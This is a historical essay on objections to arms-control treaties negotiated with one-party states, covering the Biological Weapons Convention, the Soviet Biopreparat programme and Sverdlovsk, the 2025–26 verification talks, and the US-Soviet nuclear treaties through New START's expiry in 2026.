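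India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and has stayed out. The conference that Italy and others had wanted met in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely. Non-nuclear members have since complained that the five nuclear powers enjoy permanent rights and have neglected the duty to negotiate that Mexico and Sweden wrote into Article VI. In 2017 many of these non-nuclear members helped adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the five has joined.

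Unequal terms therefore remain the central grievance, although they do not explain every deadlock. The last two review conferences before 2026 both ended without an agreed final document. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked the text over passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized.

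## 1969 to today: the Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), served as one of its three depositaries, and secretly violated it until the Soviet state collapsed. Critics therefore had an unusually good reason to reject the treaty because of who wrote it.

Britain produced the first draft of the convention on 10 July 1969. Governments had usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together, but the British proposed banning biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and its allies answered in September with a draft that covered both, arguing that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States backed Britain. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack, and American officials thought these countries would be reluctant to give them up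 without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that many neutral and non-aligned countries also opposed treating biological weapons separately, so the dispute did not neatly divide democracies from communists.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, poisons usually produced by living organisms. The United States thus gave up these weapons before it had any promise from Moscow, and would have to give up very little more under a treaty.

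On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty and submitted a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) called this a "sudden change in policy" after two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament conference then worked out a common text, as they had done for the NPT. On 5 August the United States submitted it alone, and the Soviet Union submitted it with six allies. A note to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) describes the two drafts as identical except for the title.

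In November 1971 the Foreign Office minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the text of the Biological Weapons Convention covered much the same ground as Britain's draft, "although it stems directly from a Soviet redraft" (Hansard, 1971). He was answering Greville Janner, a Member of Parliament who wanted to restore two British proposals that the final draft left out. These were an explicit ban on using biological weapons and an automatic investigation by the United Nations Secretary-General whenever a state complained of a biological attack. Godber replied that the draft was the best available compromise and that reopening it could put the treaty at risk.

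Britain had not accepted the draft at first. CBW Events' catalogue of documents and press cuttings, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists a Financial Times headline of 6 August 1971, "UK refuses to sponsor germ war ban draft", and a New York Times report five days later that Britain and Canada were proposing changes. Janner asked about what the draft omitted, and he would presumably have been satisfied if the Soviet Union itself had restored the missing provisions.

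### A ban without inspectors

Article I prohibits any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity cannot be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with weapons and equipment for delivering them. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, because the purpose decides whether an activity is legal. A laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a factory may not grow tonnes of the same bacteria to fill bombs. Because the article does not list specific agents, it also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. The disadvantage is that finding anthrax in a freezer does not by itself prove a violation.

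The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Article V, the parties promise to consult one another about any problem. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach may submit a complaint with evidence to the United Nations Security Council, and every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council begins. But the three depositaries, the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and Britain, are permanent members of the Council with a veto, so each can block an investigation of itself.

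No state made a formal complaint under Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine as disinformation.

The convention's articles do not expressly forbid the use of biological weapons, the omission that had troubled Janner. At their 1996 review conference, the parties declared that use would also violate the convention.

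### Why France and China stayed out until 1984

The United Nations General Assembly commended the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with only France abstaining. The French representative said that the treaty lacked adequate international controls and might weaken the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war. France banned biological weapons under its own law in June 1972 but did not join the convention until 27 September 1984. The French government later told a deputy that it had stayed out because the convention lacked verification (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 30960*). The convention still had no verification system when France joined, so France had evidently decided to accept the convention without one.

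China took no part in the negotiations. In 1972 its representative at the General Assembly called the convention a "sham" and criticized it for leaving chemical weapons alone. When China acceded on 15 November 1984, it said that the treaty's basic spirit agreed with its own position. Its accession statement, reproduced in *Declarations and Reservations*, still listed several defects, including the absence of a ban on use, the lack of "concrete and effective measures for supervision and verification", and weak sanctions. China may also have had an undisclosed reason for staying out until then. An American report quoted in *China Biological Overview*, published by the Washington research group Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), claims that China maintained an offensive biological programme before acceding, although China has always denied possessing such weapons.

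In the same collection, Bahrain directed the recognition objection at a democracy, declaring that its accession "shall in no way constitute recognition of Israel".

### What the Senate heard about closed societies

Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, and the Foreign Relations Committee held it for more than two years. The delay came mainly from a dispute over the Geneva Protocol, which the committee was considering together with the convention, and had little to do with the Soviet Union. Senators disagreed with the administration about whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam.

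Fred Iklé recommended the treaty in his testimony of 10 December 1974, *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. But he also raised a mild form of the cheating objection, admitting that it was difficult to verify compliance "in countries with relatively closed societies", especially with the ban on developing weapons.

Iklé gave three reasons for ratifying anyway. Biological weapons had doubtful military value because their effects were unpredictable, so the United States was not giving up a useful option and could tolerate weaker verification. They were also morally repugnant. Finally, a widely accepted ban might discourage governments from competing in secret in a field that would otherwise remain open to international cooperation. He warned the senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for other arms agreements. He mentioned the Soviet Union mainly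 as a depositary whose ratification the treaty needed, and raised no concern about its part in drafting the convention.

A letter written the next day, now in the Meselson Archive (1974), the papers of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, predicted that there would be another standoff over the Geneva Protocol and that the convention, "regarding which there are no problems", would be ratified. On 16 December the Senate approved the convention by 90 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117* (1974). No senator who voted considered Soviet co-authorship a sufficient reason to vote no, though the vote does not show what each of them thought of the Soviet government. Nineteen senators had voted against the test ban in 1963 and 15 against the NPT in 1969. The BWC was easier to support because the United States had already destroyed its stockpile.

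The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975, after all three depositaries had ratified it.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

By then the Soviet Union had begun to expand its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. Many of its scientists secretly worked on turning plague, anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases into weapons, while the Ministry of Defence ran its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, said that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff at its peak. The civilian cover suited Article I of the convention, which permits peaceful work such as vaccine research.

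In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected that the victims had inhaled spores that escaped from a military laboratory in the city. They asked the Soviet government for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet government continued to blame meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found that explanation plausible for years.

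Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers could investigate in the city itself once the Soviet Union had collapsed. The authorities had removed many hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from an official list of the dead, gravestones, surviving medical notes, and interviews with patients and bereaved families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

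The investigators then mapped where the patients had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have infected people along the path of the wind. Two local pathologists had also kept autopsy tissue, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

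The study established where the spores came from but not why the laboratory had them, and Article I allows work on anthrax for protective purposes. The Russian government's own statements largely answered that question. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was president of Russia by 1992. Early that year he acknowledged that his country had been late in carrying out the convention. He banned further offensive work in April and told a newspaper in May that military research had caused the outbreak. Russia then declared to the other parties that an offensive programme had existed until 1992. NTI writes that the programme "supposedly" closed that year, and some doubt is reasonable because foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories.

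### Did anyone call the convention void?

Article XIII allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A secret weapons programme in a depositary state would surely have qualified, but no state withdrew. In January 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, and France and China both joined later that year. By December 2025 the convention had 189 parties, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

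Some people did dismiss the treaty. In 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that the convention was deficient and could not be fixed. He argued that biotechnology was making biological weapons easier to produce and hide, and that no inspection system could reliably find them. In 1990 the French deputy Denis Jacquat assumed that the convention was "caduque" (lapsed) and asked his government about plans for a new one. He cited suspicions that about ten states possessed biological weapons.

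Feith and Jacquat had both lost faith in the convention's power to stop cheating, and Jacquat's statement comes close to calling it void. But if Britain had written every word and the Soviet Union had only acceded, Biopreparat would have violated the convention just the same, and Feith could have made the same speech.

The convention's final text came from a Soviet redraft and left out the investigations by the Secretary-General that Britain had proposed. Within a few years the Soviet Union was making biological weapons behind a civilian front, so it is reasonable to suspect that Moscow wanted a treaty it could evade. But the United States signed the same text and accepted the same lack of inspection, a loophole that an amendment or an additional agreement could close.

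Governments stayed in the convention, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they accepted Soviet authorship. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons before the treaty took effect and did not want to rebuild them. Declaring the convention void would have freed Moscow from a legal duty and gained Washington nothing, so even a government that despised Soviet authorship had good reason to keep quiet about it.

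Governments mostly responded by asking for verification. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years in a dispute over access to military laboratories. Among the wider membership, the Soviet violation strengthened a campaign for verification that had begun before Yeltsin's admission. The French government had suggested in its reply to Jacquat that the next review conference might propose a real verification system, modelled on the chemical weapons treaty that diplomats were then negotiating. That conference met in September 1991 and appointed experts to study possible measures.

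### The protocol that failed in 2001

The experts reported in 1993, and a special conference in September 1994 created a new group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. By 2001 the group's chairman had written a draft protocol. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits from an international body, and accept investigations when another party suspected a violation.

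In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not improve the world's ability to detect cheating and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks stopped. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) consider the two decades since then wasted.

China's position was also inconsistent. In 2000 it called for "a necessary verification mechanism", but when the draft appeared the following year it joined Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in objecting to it, NTI reports. China and Russia have since jointly asked for a binding protocol with effective verification. They took little risk in asking, because they expected the United States to refuse. Still, for a quarter of a century the most prominent opponent of a verification protocol was the United States, a democracy, while Russia publicly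 supported one despite being the successor to the Soviet state that had cheated.

### The working group and Trump's AI proposal

In 2022 the parties set up another working group. Its mandate, to "strengthen the effectiveness" of the convention, is worded much like the 1994 one. The group deals with seven topics, including compliance and verification, and decides by consensus. It is also designing two permanent bodies, one to advise on new science and one to help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes. The current draft would leave verification to a further group, which would discuss possible measures and whether any should be legally binding.

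On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons. The White House published no plan. Fluegel reports that Russia nevertheless called the idea "brilliant".

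American officials explained the proposal at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in the convention's voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. None of these uses would give an inspector access to a closed laboratory. According to The Trench, DiNanno mentioned verification only briefly at the end and did not connect it with AI. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI will be, but that none expects it to close the verification gap by itself. Some doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon.

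Some American opposition to the proposal resembled the letters voters sent to Senator Hartke in 1963. The New American's *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* attacked the president for offering a role to the United Nations, which it called a "globalist body with planetary ambitions".

The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of the parties, which broke up after one day. Richard Guthrie's account of the August 2026 session, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction at recent meetings. The United States also held up several passages. It questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification and opposed letting donors that are not parties to the convention,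 such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer countries.

In August the United States proposed deleting a sentence in the draft that mentioned the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, which are principles for scientists that Tianjin University developed with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. Iran suggested that the group should only "take note" of the guidelines, and China replied that it had already retreated from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would go no further. CBW Events records no reason for the American proposal. The United States may have disliked the Chinese name on the guidelines, their contents, or giving China a diplomatic success, and only the first of these would be close to an objection to authorship.

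By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. No part is final until the whole is agreed, so a single delegation can still block the report. The group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, the annual meeting follows on 14–16 December, and a review conference is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) that some delegates have privately begun to wonder about using another forum. He thinks the Geneva Protocol is the obvious choice because it could support investigations of alleged biological attacks, though it bans only the use of these weapons.

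## 1972 to 2026: nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow

On 26 May 1972, less than seven weeks after governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear agreements in Moscow. Later leaders signed several more. Washington and Moscow negotiated these texts alone, so Soviet officials had as much control over the wording as American ones. In the same years, American conservatives, exiles, and dissidents inside the Soviet Union made some of the harshest criticisms of the Soviet system. The objection that a one-party state had helped write the text was therefore more likely to win support in debates over these agreements than in those over the test ban or the NPT.

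| Treaty | Main limits on each side | Means of checking | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, later one | Satellites and other remote monitoring | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and other remote monitoring | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Remote monitoring and on-site inspection | 93–5 |
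| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Remote monitoring and on-site inspection | 93–6 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Remote monitoring and on-site inspection | 71–26 |

### Why each side agreed to stay exposed

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, since it would then have to stop only the few that survived its attack. Its rival would see the danger, build more missiles and keep them ready to launch at short notice. If neither country can defend itself, each can still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by starting a war.

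This mutual vulnerability also weakened the objection that the other side might cheat. Both countries had large arsenals, with many warheads on submarines that were hard to find, so twenty hidden missiles would not have let the Soviet Union disarm the United States. A violation had to be large to make much difference, and large violations are harder to hide.

The two governments looked for violations using what the treaty calls "national technical means", chiefly satellites, radars and listening posts. Satellites photographed missile fields, shipyards and bomber bases, and analysts counted the silos and submarine launch tubes. During test flights, radars tracked the missile while listening posts recorded the radio signals it sent back to its engineers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal what the other was meant to see. Cameras could not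 show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile.

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. One of the two opponents, James Buckley of New York, objected to giving up future defences, including any based in space. His objection would have applied equally to a treaty with a democracy.

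### Henry Jackson and the price of trade

The other agreement of May 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, partly because the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and bombers, which the agreement did not cover. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, thought this was a bad deal. He voted for the ABM Treaty but proposed an amendment to request that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted the amendment in September by 56 votes to 35.

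Jackson attacked the Soviet system itself mainly through trade. In August 1972 Moscow began charging educated emigrants, many of them Jews, a heavy tax for their schooling. Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Senate approved the proposal 88 to 0 in December 1974. Moscow rejected the trade agreement on those terms, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

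Before the vote, Jackson had exchanged letters with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger about Soviet assurances that more people could leave. If he had thought the Soviet government had no right to make commitments, he would have had little reason to seek these assurances. In 1979 he called SALT II "appeasement in its purest form" because he thought its terms favoured the Soviet Union, so he presumably would have accepted a jointly written treaty with better terms.

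McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, studied three nuclear negotiations between 1955 and 1966 and advised officials to separate possible areas of cooperation from other issues. His cases all predate Jackson's amendment, and Jackson could have replied that free emigration was worth a lost trade deal. President Reagan later raised both arms control and human rights without making one a condition of the other. A briefing book for his 1988 Moscow summit, held by the Reagan Library, lists prisoners of conscience and religious rights separately from the INF Treaty.

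### Solzhenitsyn and Sakharov on promises from a closed society

The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom the Soviet government had expelled in 1974, spoke to American trade unionists in Washington and New York in the summer of 1975. He argued that détente, the easing of tension between the two powers, needed a firmer basis than smiles and signatures. He reasoned that a government cannot easily break an agreement overnight if it answers to a free press, public opinion and an elected parliament. Soviet leaders answered to none of these, so he thought their signatures guaranteed nothing. He also rejected the Soviet demand that foreigners keep out of the country's internal affairs, and begged his audience to "interfere as much as you can".

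Solzhenitsyn's argument is mostly a cheating objection, but better satellites would not have satisfied him, because he wanted the Soviet public to be able to hold its rulers to their word. He also came close to the authorization objection when he distinguished the Soviet peoples from the party that spoke for them, but he did not argue that arms treaties were illegitimate because of how they were drafted. He would have distrusted a Soviet promise just as much if Americans had written all of it.

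Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made a similar case from Moscow. In August 1973 he warned Western reporters that détente without democratization would be dangerous, because the West would be helping a closed and heavily armed country whose neighbours could not see what it was doing. The next month he wrote to Congress supporting Jackson's amendment. In his 1975 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, which his wife, Yelena Bonner, read in Oslo, he connected international trust and disarmament with freedom of information and conscience.

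Sakharov nevertheless favoured disarmament agreements with the one-party government that was persecuting him. In February 1987, soon after his release from internal exile, he told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should reach a treaty sooner by no longer making cuts in long-range missiles conditional on American limits to missile defence.

### The Helsinki Final Act and the Baltic exiles

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada and almost every European state signed the Helsinki Final Act. The 35 governments promised to respect one another's frontiers, settle disputes peacefully, and uphold human rights and self-determination. The Act was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it.

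The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference for years, hoping to secure the borders it had drawn in Eastern Europe after 1945. Exiles from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which Stalin had annexed in 1940, feared that President Ford was about to accept the annexation. Polish, Ukrainian and other East European groups shared their anger. Solzhenitsyn accused Ford of going to Helsinki to betray Eastern Europe and acknowledge its slavery. Reagan, who was preparing to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said that all Americans should oppose the agreement.

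This was almost purely the recognition objection. The exiles feared that both the Soviet Union and the West would keep the promise on frontiers; they did not expect the Soviet Union to break it. Who had drafted the text mattered little, because American officials could have written a promise about frontiers that did as much harm.

Ford gave the same answer that defenders of the test ban had given about East Germany. On 25 July he told representatives of the East European communities that the United States had never recognized the annexation of the Baltic states and was not doing so now. The Final Act also allowed governments to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which West Germany had insisted on. Opinion of the document later shifted because dissidents in Moscow, Prague and elsewhere formed groups to record breaches of its human rights provisions. Exiles who had called the text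 a surrender could now quote it against the Soviet government.

### SALT II, the Committee on the Present Danger and Reagan

Former officials and academics founded the Committee on the Present Danger in November 1976. In their opening statement, they called a "Soviet drive for dominance" the main threat to peace and freedom. Paul Nitze, one of the founders, had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. He became perhaps the best-informed critic of SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. He argued that the treaty left the Soviet Union with enough large, accurate missiles to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. After such a strike, he argued, a president might have to choose between giving way and ordering an attack on Soviet cities, which would lead to a Soviet attack on American cities.

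Members of the committee disliked communism, but they made a military case about numbers and accuracy. Several later negotiated with Moscow for Reagan. Nitze led the American delegation at the first INF talks, and Eugene Rostow, another founder, ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II. He left the treaty with the Senate and still maintained that it served American security, though his request is often described as a withdrawal. The Senate never voted on the treaty. As with the NPT after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, opponents had a new reason to distrust Moscow and to avoid a ceremony with it, although the text had not changed.

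At his first press conference as president, on 29 January 1981, Reagan said that Soviet leaders "reserve unto themselves the right to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". He explained that they recognized no morality except what furthered their cause, and that Americans should keep this in mind when doing business with them. This attack on the regime's character is probably the best-known statement of the cheating objection by any American president. But Reagan still favored dealing with the Soviet Union, and said at the same press conference that he wanted to negotiate real reductions in nuclear weapons. His administration avoided undercutting SALT II's limits until 1986, even though he had campaigned against the treaty and the Senate had never approved it.

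### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. An inland radar can help direct interceptors over the territory around it, so it could form part of a national missile defence, which the treaty banned. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

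The Reagan administration raised its complaint about the Soviet radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that the two governments had set up to discuss compliance. It also accused the Soviet Union in public reports to Congress, cautiously at first and without qualification from 1985. Moscow countered with complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let three members of Congress and a group of experts tour the unfinished building, and it stopped construction soon afterwards. Washington continued to demand demolition and refused to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles until the matter was settled. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union then demolished it.

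This took six years, and the admission came only when Mikhail Gorbachev's government was changing course at home, so it is hard to know whether the same pressure would have worked on Brezhnev. Under the law of treaties, the United States could have tried to end the agreement over a material breach, but it stayed in until June 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew to build defences against other countries' missiles. By then Russia had replaced the Soviet Union, and the Communist Party had been out of power for more than ten years.

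### Inspectors at the missile factories

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, and disagreement over inspections was one reason the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. In the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted more intrusive inspections than any earlier arms agreement had required.

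The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. In July and August 1988 inspectors visited the bases to check the lists. Other teams watched as crews burned, crushed or blew up the missiles, and inspectors returned to each base after it closed. For 13 years each country could also demand short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first. A team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site. The hosts had nine hours to take the team there.

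One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk near the Urals, needed closer attention because it had assembled the SS-20, a mobile missile the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. Parts of the two looked much alike, so American inspectors lived beside the factory and monitored its gates day and night. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and later used an X-ray machine to check that an SS-25 container held no SS-20 stage. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. By the treaty's deadline in 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

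Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, was the treaty's leading opponent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*, he pointed out that American intelligence agencies disagreed about the number of SS-20s, and argued that the Soviets could have hidden hundreds. This was a real gap, because inspectors could visit only the types of site that the treaty covered. But a secret missile force would need crews, maintenance and occasional test flights, all of which satellites and radars had some chance of detecting. Hidden missiles would also become less reliable the longer they stayed in storage.

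### Helms's motion to declare the INF Treaty invalid

On 18 May 1988, the first full day of floor debate, Helms asked the Senate to rule the treaty invalid because Gorbachev had lacked the authority to sign it. Gorbachev was general secretary of the Communist Party and a member of the Presidium, the Soviet Union's collective head of state, but he was neither its chairman nor the foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported Helms's claim that the leader of a party could not "bind the Soviet state". Steve Symms, a Republican from Idaho, was his main supporter. The Senate set the motion aside by 91 votes to 6 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 565*).

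Helms's challenge to Gorbachev's authority to sign came closer than any other prominent critic's attack on these treaties to a formal claim that a one-party state's political system made an agreement void. He was right that the most powerful man in a communist country might hold no leading state office. His argument also had some basis in treaty law, since in December 1987 Gorbachev held none of the offices whose holders automatically represent their states under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention.

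But under the same article, someone else can represent a state if the states concerned clearly intended to treat that person as its representative, and Brezhnev had signed the ABM Treaty as general secretary in 1972. The Presidium also still had to ratify the INF Treaty after Gorbachev signed it, and did so on 28 May.

Helms's motion also assumed that a properly appointed Soviet official could have bound the country. His objection would not have applied if Foreign Minister Shevardnadze had signed the same document, so it was not about the Soviet role in writing the treaty, or about the exile's complaint that unelected rulers cannot commit their people. The motion may have been mostly tactical, since Helms tried many other ways of stopping the treaty. In January he had sent the CIA material that he said revealed a major Soviet violation. He also complained in committee that the treaty destroyed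 missiles but let each side keep the warheads. Negotiators replied that the United States had wanted this arrangement. Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reports that they wanted to guard against a shortage of bomb material and keep sensitive designs away from Soviet inspectors.

Proposals about Soviet cheating attracted more support than the claim of invalidity:

- Symms wanted to postpone the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet Union was obeying the ABM Treaty, which would have meant settling the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The Senate set this aside by 85 votes to 11, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 566*.
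- A similar demand about biological and chemical weapons failed by 86 votes to 11, and one about the 1963 test ban by 87 to 10.
- Helms wanted the president to certify Soviet figures for the SS-20 before the two governments exchanged ratifications. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* shows that 13 senators voted to keep this proposal alive and 81 to set it aside.
- Another Helms amendment would have let either country leave if the other supplied false information. Voteview counts 9 senators in favour.

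A senator who wants better data or proof of compliance is still willing, at least in principle, to live under a treaty that Soviet officials helped write. *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (Ericson 1988), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, likewise described senators who might approve the treaty only with modifications or clarifications. Some of these proposed changes were surely meant to wreck the treaty by forcing new talks, but their sponsors chose arguments about safety because they expected these to persuade colleagues.

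Conservatives outside the Senate used harsher language. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and newspaper advertisements compared him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Although the Munich agreement involved a dictatorship, people remember it for what Chamberlain gave away rather than for who drafted it. Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat who supported the treaty, answered that Americans would not believe the Soviets had fooled "our most virulently anti-Communist President", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*.

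The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5. Helms, Symms, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming voted against it, as did one Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that even optimistic supporters had expected about ten opponents.

### What the public expected

Many Americans supported arms treaties without trusting the Soviet Union to keep them. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble wrote in Foreign Affairs in 1984 that most of the public believed Moscow had used détente to build up its forces, and that most still wanted negotiations because they thought nobody could win a nuclear war. In polls, large majorities favoured a nuclear freeze, a proposed halt to building new weapons on both sides, but support dropped sharply when interviewers asked people to suppose that the Soviets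 could cheat without being caught.

These answers suggest that inspection mattered a good deal to public support. They are weaker evidence about authorship, because pollsters seldom asked whether Soviet involvement in drafting a treaty made it unacceptable. Some respondents may have thought it did.

### From START I to the end of New START

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved within five months. In May 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to take on the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty. The US Senate approved it that October by 93 votes to 6. The successor governments had good reason to condemn the Soviet government, but they accepted the treaty it had negotiated as a commitment of the state they had inherited.

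Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. By then Russia had several legal parties and regular elections, so the term "one-party state" fits it poorly, although Vladimir Putin and his allies had left the opposition little chance of winning. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, a much narrower margin than in 1988 or 1992. Republican opponents argued mainly that it might restrict missile defence, that it did not cover Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and that its inspections were weaker than those of START I. Senate opposition had grown even though Russia was less repressive than the Soviet Union of 1972. Party politics in Washington and the details of the treaty explain this better than the Russian political system does.

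The INF Treaty ended first, in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended 18 years earlier. SCEEUS's *The end of nuclear arms control?* notes that Russia suspended New START in 2023 but said it would continue to observe the treaty's limits. Moscow proposed keeping the limits for a year after the treaty expired, but President Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

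New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* points out that this left the United States and Russia without a bilateral nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in decades. They still use some Cold War arrangements to reduce the risk of accidents, including advance notice of missile launches. In May, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping jointly criticized Washington for letting the treaty lapse.

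### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

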